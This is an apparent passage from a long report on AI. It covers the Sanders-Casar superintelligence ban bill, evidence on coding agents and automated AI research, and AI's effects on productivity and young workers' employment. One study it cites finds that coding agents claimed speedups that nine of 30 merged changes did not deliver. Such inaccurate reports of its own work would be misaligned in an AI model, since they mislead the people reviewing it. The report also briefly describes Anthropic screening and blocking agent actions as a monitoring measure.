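In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that superintelligence usually means AI that goes beyond AGI. But the sponsors' early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Under that definition, which is close to many definitions of AGI, a system that only equalled people could have been illegal.

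The text introduced later that month was narrower. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it covered only systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The word "most" raises the same problem here as in OpenAI's charter, but under this text some violations carry a penalty of up to 20 years in prison.

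The bill doesn't rely on this definition alone. It also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six of these traits, and having one is enough. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call describe several, including the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
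- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

A regulator could test for some of these traits without deciding whether a system was AGI, which is an advantage, but the traits are broad. Reason argues persuasively that the bill would outlaw today's leading models, citing the sponsors' own press release, in which they say that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Almost any chatbot can also write a convincing lie when asked, so the deception trait, read literally, could cover systems far less capable than Astra.

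It also creates a problem inside the bill, which would pause advanced AI only until a new federal department had written safety rules. If most advanced systems already have a banned trait, the end of the pause wouldn't help their developers until they removed that trait. Under the early summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but developers may not be able to remove a model's skill at AI research without making the model much worse at programming.

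The sponsors apply the pause itself to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, Stan reports. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from September 2025, would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI and uses a threshold ten times higher, according to Congress Docket's summary. Developers can count operations much more easily than they can measure intelligence, but the count leaves out improvements made after training, such as the harness change that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

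Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Reason points out that the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so a narrower law would need a new definition too. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against "artificial superintelligence systems", though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind rarely become law.

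People's views on whether AGI has arrived don't determine their views on these laws. Marcus denies that AGI has arrived, but he supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and applies to only one country.

### Who gains from saying yes or no?

An AI company that declares AGI may attract customers, investors and staff, and its suppliers may sell more chips. Campaigners for strict regulation can also benefit from the claim, because lawmakers are more likely to act on a danger that already exists.

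Other people gain from denying that a system is AGI. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft would have lost revenue if the panel had verified AGI. If the Sanders and Casar bill passed, developers would have a strong reason to say their systems met none of its definitions. Critics who have spent years predicting that language models would fail have reputations to protect.

These incentives can change quickly. In 2025, OpenAI could have stopped paying Microsoft if it declared AGI and the panel agreed. Its payments haven't depended on AGI since the April revision, so they can't explain why Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached it, though he still had a commercial incentive to say so.

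An incentive makes a statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a system meets some definition of AGI. Its maker would say that it does 90% of the time if this is true, and 80% of the time if it is false. After hearing the maker say so, you should put the chance at

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

If an independent tester would also say yes 90% of the time when the claim is true, but only 10% of the time when it is false, a yes from the tester should raise your estimate from 50% to 90%. The maker's yes is almost no evidence, but it is no reason to lower your estimate below 50%. A denial from a critic who would have denied the claim anyway is also almost no evidence.

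Statements against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The bill would stop much of their employers' most advanced work, so they probably mean what they say. Their sincerity is still only weak evidence that superintelligence is close, and they were commenting on its dangers, not claiming that AGI had arrived.

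## How has AI changed software development?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and some other technology firms, where developers spend more of their time deciding what to build and checking the results. The output of finished software has risen much less than the volume of code. Outside the technology industry, there is little evidence of a large change so far.

### How a software task runs now

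Developers keep a program's code in a shared repository. To change it, a developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits, and a colleague reviews it before somebody merges it into the shared code. Teams that use coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have kept this procedure, but the agent does most of the steps in the middle:

1. A person describes the goal and what would count as success.
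2. The agent reads the relevant files and works out an approach, which the person may correct.
3. It edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass.
4. It opens a pull request that explains the change.
5. An automated reviewer, often another AI, looks for bugs and security flaws.
6. A person reads the change, then approves it or asks for revisions.
7. The team releases the new version, watches for faults and reverts the change (undoes it) if it causes trouble.

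People who use coding agents mostly decide what to do and leave the agent to decide how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to edit. A typical session had about four prompts, and the agent took around ten actions after each one. The analysis excludes agents that run unattended, so it probably understates how much people now delegate.

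Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

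Code written by an AI agent can pass its tests and still be wrong. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) mentions an agent whose code passed its numerical tests even though the physics in one calculation was invalid. The physicist supervising the agent caught the mistake, but a programmer who didn't know the physics could easily have approved the code.

### How much of the code AI writes

Companies report high shares of AI-written code, but they count different things. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) takes the latest Anthropic figure from the company's prospectus for its stock market listing. The Google and Microsoft figures come from the companies' chief executives, as cited in the research review *Vibe Coding* (2026). The last row is a software company studied on condition of anonymity in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal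 and colleagues, 2026).

| Company | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into production code |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions", which the prospectus doesn't define |
| Google, 2026 | 75% | New code, which engineers then approve |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in some projects |
| Mid-sized business software company, April 2026 | About 90% | Pull requests that the company labels as AI-authored |

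Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's own code. *Vibe Coding* also reports that each week the payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests in which agents wrote all the code.

The volume of code has grown even faster than AI's share of it. Anthropic's prospectus puts the average amount of code per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 at over 45 times the 2024 level. In June, the company put the second-quarter figure at 8 times the 2024 level. Either output rose more than fivefold in one quarter or the two figures measure different things. The June figure was for code that the typical engineer merged, whereas the prospectus gives an average for code "contributed". A few engineers who run many agents would raise the average without changing the typical engineer's output.

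OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. At the 90th percentile the figure was over $7,000 a day. Willison (2026) notes that the median had been close to zero in February and about $150 in June, and guessed that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as Astra. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the researchers' total use has recently been doubling about every month. These figures measure how much computing the agents consume, which can be a lot even when an agent is badly directed.

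### Why more code doesn't mean as much more value

Lines of code measure volume, so an agent that writes ten lines where two would do raises the count while making the program worse. The number of merged pull requests shows how many changes a team accepted, but a developer can split one change into three. Finished features are closer to what a customer pays for, though they are harder to count and customers may ignore them. The company ultimately wants customer value, but that may take months to appear and depends on much besides the code.

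Anthropic's own figures for 2026 are smaller when they measure something closer to useful output. The last figure comes from its August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

| What Anthropic measured | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer per day, third quarter | Over 45 times the 2024 level |
| Code merged per day by the typical engineer, second quarter | 8 times the 2024 level |
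| Output with AI, by the median estimate of 130 research staff, March | About 4 times the output without AI |
| Speed of AI research, August | Significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |

Anthropic calls the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and expects that its staff's estimate was somewhat high too. Part of the explanation is Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time needed to deliver a feature, and AI makes it 45 times faster while everything else stays the same. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of only

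1 / (0.6 + 0.4/45) ≈ 1.6

Even merged code may not work as described. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that agents claimed made a program faster. Eighteen produced the claimed speedup, three produced less than claimed, and nine produced no significant speedup or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample is small and covers only performance fixes, for which it is easy to claim a gain without measuring it. In the wider study, only 11% of the agents' fixes included a performance test or benchmark.

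The best evidence on what reaches customers is a 2026 study by Demirer and others, which *The Customer Is the Builder* summarises. Developers' gains from AI were smaller for new projects and releases than for commits, the individual changes they save as they work. Software marketplaces had more new applications, but people's total use of applications didn't rise to match. The new applications may still have been useful, since some may have replaced worse ones, but the benefit to customers grew far less than the amount of code.

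### METR's two experiments

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in repositories they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR's trial is now dated because agents have improved enormously since then, but it still gives a reason to distrust self-reports. O'Reilly reports that in late 2025 Anthropic's engineers estimated their own productivity boost at 50%. The median estimate of 4 times came only a few months later, from a different group of staff. Some of that rise is probably real, but the trial shows that developers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them.

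METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. The confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both include the possibility of no effect.

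METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts the time to 2 hours on five of them and makes no difference on the other five. The total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. But if the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI doesn't help, even a perfectly run trial will show no saving.

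The study also had smaller problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers. Some who took part found it hard to record their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent was running, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

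It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving every developer the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the tasks where AI helps most, but would be less like their real work. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or nothing would deter even more AI enthusiasts.

### Field studies inside firms

The field study by He and colleagues is the most informative because it follows the same developers for 28 months. In June 2025 their company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

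Developers who adopted AI early already produced far more pull requests than their colleagues. Comparing users with non-users would therefore have credited AI with a lead that these developers had anyway. The researchers instead compared each developer with the same person before adoption. Their basic model is

log(y) = α + β₁ × Adopted + β₂ × Post + ε

The symbols mean the following:

- y is the number of pull requests a developer wrote in a month.
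- α is that developer's usual level.
- Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise.
- Post is 1 in months after the doubling goal was announced and 0 before.
- β₁ is the change that comes with using AI. A value of 0.113 would mean 12% more pull requests, because e^0.113 is about 1.12.
- ε is the variation that the model doesn't explain.

More detailed versions of the analysis separate the initial jump from the gain that comes with practice, and remove changes that affected everyone in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Across the company, pull requests per engineer had nearly doubled by April 2026, the tenth month. The study therefore attributes much, but not all, of that increase to AI.

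The developers didn't reach the target just by working more days or splitting up their changes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger and included proportionally more features and bug fixes. However, developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound for the industry because the conditions were so favourable.

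*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. Those who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the gain lasted throughout. These engineers already had an older form of Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents, not the total gain from AI.

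Another Microsoft study, which He and colleagues cite, found that engineers wrote about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. This is weaker evidence, because an engineer with a lot to finish may both use more AI and write more pull requests that week.

These studies suggest gains of roughly a quarter to a half in merged changes, well below the multiples that AI companies report for code. Both studies end in April 2026, months before Astra.

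### Defects, maintenance and review

At the company with the doubling goal, the share of changes that developers later reverted or had to fix stayed flat. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests by five agents with a matched group by humans, using data from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the human rate, but quality varied between agents. Developers may give agents easier work, so the lower rate doesn't prove that Codex is more reliable than human programmers.

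Other evidence is less reassuring. The analytics company Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026. *Vibe Coding* reports that individuals kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains. If developers write twice as many pull requests with the same error rate, bugs per developer will double, which explains some of the increase in bugs but not the rise in incidents per pull request. How well a team tests and reviews its code probably matters a great deal.

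Some problems appear only when somebody has to change the code again. An earlier study by He and others found that open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor moved faster at first, but their code became more complex and stayed that way. Complex code is harder to understand and change, so developers may later lose the time they saved at the start. A controlled experiment found no such problem when new developers built on code that other people had written with AI. Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026.

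The extra pull requests have put the most strain on reviewers. He and colleagues found that each reviewer handled about twice as many as before, and that a growing number of reviewers approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review. A quick approval may be fine for a small change with good tests, but on a complex change it means nobody on the team has really understood the code. Team members also learn how the program works by reviewing each other's code.

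Automated reviewers can make up for some of this. Anthropic found that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Anthropic also says human review has become a bottleneck in its work.

### Automating AI research

Anthropic also uses agents to develop its next models. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. "Led" refers to level AL4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, according to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026). Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work but wasn't fully autonomous in any of it. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

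At that scale, people can't read everything the agents do. Anthropic automatically screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 actions.

In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Agent time doesn't measure how much research gets done, since an agent can spend hours on a dead end. Agents also still need a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

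Choosing what to do next remains harder for AI than carrying it out. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked its models to suggest a better step. An AI judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April, 64% of the time. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The first result alone therefore greatly overstates the model's judgement.

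Agents did better when people supplied the goal. Anthropic asked a group of them to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring.

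Epoch AI's benchmark InnovationEval tests whether AI can automate AI research. In Epoch's newsletter of 8 October, Stewart summarises the result as "not yet". But AI can speed up research without automating it, and Anthropic says in its August risk report that this is already happening.

### Roles, team size and junior hiring

Engineers at the AI companies are increasingly supervising agents. One Anthropic employee said in May that it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself". In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in about six months, while the share spent running software, analysing data and writing documents grew.

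People outside software jobs are also writing more code. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations had a verified success, such as a passing test, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Knowledge of the problem mattered more. Novices reached verified success in 15% of all sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with intermediate or higher expertise. An accountant who knows how a reconciliation should work may now get a useful program without waiting for a developer. OpenAI says the number of non-developers using Codex within the company has grown 12-fold since August 2025.

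There is much less evidence that teams have got smaller. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes one developer who directed several agents in place of a team, working on existing software in a regulated business. It shows that this can work, but it is a single case. Shopify requires teams to show why AI can't do a job before they ask for more staff, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. These policies show what managers want, but not how many developers they employ. A company whose engineers produce 50% more can either cut staff or keep everyone and get through more of its backlog.

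AI could help or hurt junior developers. In a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, an earlier coding assistant raised output by 26% on average. Most of the gain went to juniors, which would make them better value to employers. But agents can now do some of the work that companies used to give beginners. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, estimates that Astra can do two days of a junior AI engineer's routine work for $100, while a person would cost $200 to $1,000 a day. The estimate leaves out the time a senior engineer spends checking the result.

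Junior developers may also lose chances to learn. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical questions because so few people came. Agents answer these questions faster, but a beginner who always asks an agent has fewer reasons to talk to an experienced colleague.

We can't tell from this evidence whether companies are hiring fewer juniors because of AI, since the studies by He and colleagues and by Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured output rather than hiring. Interest rates and past over-hiring also affect how many developers companies hire, so a good test would compare junior hiring at companies that adopted agents early with junior hiring at similar companies that adopted them late.

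### Is "reshaped" the right word?

Engineers at the AI laboratories wrote nearly all their own code at the start of 2025, and now AI writes most of it. It would be premature to call the research process as a whole automated, because people still choose the problems and often have to step in.

The description is also fair for technology firms that have adopted agents heavily, as long as it refers to how people write and review code. "Noticeably faster" would be more accurate for their output. These firms may not be able to copy the laboratories, which make their own models and don't pay the full market price to use them. One OpenAI engineer ran about 100 Codex agents on an open-source project for a month, and The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that OpenAI covered the bill. Few managers would approve a bill that large for one engineer's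 project.

For other employers, the evidence doesn't yet justify the word. He and colleagues cite a public-sector study that found no significant change in productivity. Their own study found gains mostly in newer repositories and very little in old ones. Banks, insurers and government departments depend on a lot of old code, so they may gain less than a young software company with the same tools. Much of their work also involves connecting and configuring large systems, which is still difficult for agents. Newer models may be better at working with old code and large systems, but the field studies don't cover those models.

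## Has AI changed productivity and employment in the wider economy?

AI makes people faster at some kinds of office work, but there is little sign of this yet in company profits or national productivity. Total employment in the United States has kept growing. The clearest change is that American firms have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the jobs AI can help with most. Economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

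### One well-studied workplace

The best-known workplace study outside programming is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It covers more than 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who helped people use a company's business software. The company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats, which they could use, edit or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet have it.

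Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The less experienced and skilled agents gained the most, in both speed and quality. The most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. An agent with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as one with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The assistant was trained on earlier chats, so it could pass on the best agents' habits to beginners.

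This is good evidence that even an early language model could raise output in a real job, but we can't infer from it what happens to employment. If each agent resolves 15% more problems per hour, the company needs 13% fewer agents to resolve the same number of problems (1/1.15 ≈ 0.87). But the company may keep all its agents if cheaper support leads it to offer more.

### What workers and firms report

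Surveys cover many more employers, but they depend on what people say. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and office clerks. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work, and 7% used one every day. Where the employer encouraged their use, supplied its own chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one, 28% used one every day, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. These measures may not explain the whole difference, since employers have more reason to invest in chatbots when chatbots suit the work.

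Most users (85%) said they put the time they saved into other tasks. At workplaces that actively promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had also taken on completely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Payroll records can't show this kind of change, because someone who saves an hour on reports and spends it on clients works the same hours for the same pay.

More recent surveys of firms also show more reorganisation than job loss. In August 2026 the New York Fed found that 34% of service firms using AI were retraining staff and 4% reported layoffs, according to *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them* (Slok, 2026). Among manufacturers the figures were 22% and 0%. These are shares of firms, so they don't show how many people each firm retrained or laid off. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey by Ivan Yotzov and others, in which many firms had adopted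 AI but saw little effect on employment or revenue per worker.

According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a European Central Bank survey found that firms that use AI deeply are more likely than others to add staff. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because a growing firm is more likely both to hire and to buy new software.

### Has AI paid off outside the technology industry?

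Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued in October that AI "has delivered zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" (Slashdot, *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says*, 2026). He compares the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Fortune (2026) reports that profit margins at the seven rose from about 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while margins at the rest stayed around 10%. Revenue per worker at the 493 also looks flat. Slok adds that mainstream companies now see their AI spending as a cost to control, while start-ups backed by venture capital keep spending more.

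The best evidence against "zero" comes from Apollo itself. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to find the occupations with the heaviest AI use. In those occupations, they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. They put the workers' loss at $28 billion a year and suggest that firms are capturing AI's productivity gains by holding down pay, which would mean that AI is paying off for employers.

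A payoff of that size would barely change profit margins. For companies with a combined revenue of $10 trillion, $28 billion is 0.28% of revenue, so even receiving all of it would raise a 10% margin to only about 10.3%.

The wage study found a decline of 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, but no significant effect on top earners. This is a strange pattern for a tool that people use mostly for office work. Pay for low-wage jobs rose unusually fast just after the pandemic, so part of the later slowdown may be unrelated to AI.

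Margins also change for many other reasons. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, notes that health care margins have halved since 2015, and most of that period came before ChatGPT. A hospital group could save money with AI and still report lower profits. Competition may also force companies to pass their savings on as lower prices, which would benefit customers but leave margins unchanged. Slok's figures are good evidence that any payoff outside technology is too small to see in the accounts of large companies. To find out whether it is zero, we would need to compare heavy AI users among the 493 with similar companies that use little AI.

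### National productivity

Slok also sees no sign of AI in productivity growth. The two main measures are labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A firm that buys a lot of new servers may raise its labour productivity without raising its TFP, so TFP is the better test of whether AI helps the economy get more from the same resources.

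Both measures could miss a moderate effect. Suppose AI makes the people who do a tenth of the country's work 15% more productive over three years, and nobody else's productivity changes. National output per hour would rise by about 1.5%, or half a percentage point a year. US productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next, partly because recessions and recoveries change who is working. A single year's growth is therefore weak evidence of whether AI is raising productivity.

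Forecasts differ by much more than this. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The effect Acemoglu expects is too small for national statistics ever to confirm. Job losses on the scale Amodei described would be obvious, and nothing like them had appeared by mid-2026, although most of the five years remained.

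### Young workers in American payroll records

The most influential employment study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who first published it in August 2025 and updated it a year later. They use records from ADP, a payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups ranked by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up.

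| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | +6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed group | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | About +10% |

The study's headline figure of 19% comes from the two middle rows of the table. Employment among exposed young workers is now at 89% of its starting level. If they had kept pace with other people their age, it would be at 110%, so it is 19% lower than it would have been (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Part of this gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs have gone. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

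The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations, not from those workers leaving or losing their jobs at a higher rate. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, with no similar pattern where they mostly use it to help with tasks they still do themselves. We would expect this if AI were replacing some beginners' work. Base pay has changed much less than employment, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

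### How much of the gap could have another cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. These are their estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, at firms present in the records since 2018. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals based on the published standard errors.

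| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote and hybrid work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the ranges in the last two rows include zero. If something other than AI has hurt graduates' prospects, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower estimate is closer to the truth. But AI is good at the written, formal knowledge that people learn at university. If that is why graduates' prospects have worsened, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. The two explanations are hard to separate with these data, because none of the least exposed occupations employs mainly graduates.

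Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, had risen by about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall could just be the end of a pandemic boom. The remaining 17 are harder to explain that way, because relative employment was back to its pre-pandemic level by late 2022 and kept falling for more than three years.

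More seriously, the gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP records, but only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, with a range from 5.5 points behind to 1 point ahead. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau has changed how it weights the survey, which may explain some of the difference. ADP's clients in the sample are also larger than average, so some young people may have found similar work at small firms outside the sample.

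Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, that they can't yet tell how much of the change AI caused. They also disclose that after they improved their data, the estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method. The evidence for a hiring problem among young people in office jobs exposed to AI is strong, but the 19% figure is probably too high for the whole country.

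### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Exposure is only an estimate of what AI could do, so a more direct test is to compare employers that use AI with employers that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard did this by linking their survey to Danish government records of everyone's hours and earnings up to December 2024. They compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

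Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they had also earned more before chatbots existed. Once the researchers allowed for this, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out any average effect above 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved over an hour a day, had no detectable gain in pay. However, chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, often a better-paid one.

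Early-career employment has declined in several occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not reduced their share of young workers more than other workplaces had. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point.

That sounds tiny, but young workers had only about 8% of the jobs, so a third of a point is about 4% of their share. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots. If each had suffered the largest fall that the data allow, the overall share would have dropped by

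0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The actual drop was about 0.6 points. The study's results are therefore consistent with chatbot adoption causing up to nearly a quarter of it, though the best estimate is that it caused none. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because many people used chatbots at workplaces that didn't encourage them. The data end before coding agents and other recent systems became common, so they can't rule out larger effects since then.

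*Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports the same pattern in France. Permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment at other firms.

### New graduates

Two American studies published in September 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, and their earnings fell by 13%. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a monthly household survey from June to August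 2026 and finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees.

They can both be right, partly because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also average over all graduates. If a fifth of graduates have highly exposed majors and their employment rate falls by 5 points, the average for all graduates falls by only 1 point.

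A household survey could easily miss a change that small. If it included 1,000 recent graduates whose true unemployment rate was 7%, the measured rate could be off by up to about 1.6 points by chance alone, and a comparison between two years would be even less precise. Fairlie and Wu also checked a broader rate that included graduates who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. That rate was nearly two points higher, but it hadn't risen significantly either.

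### Customer support

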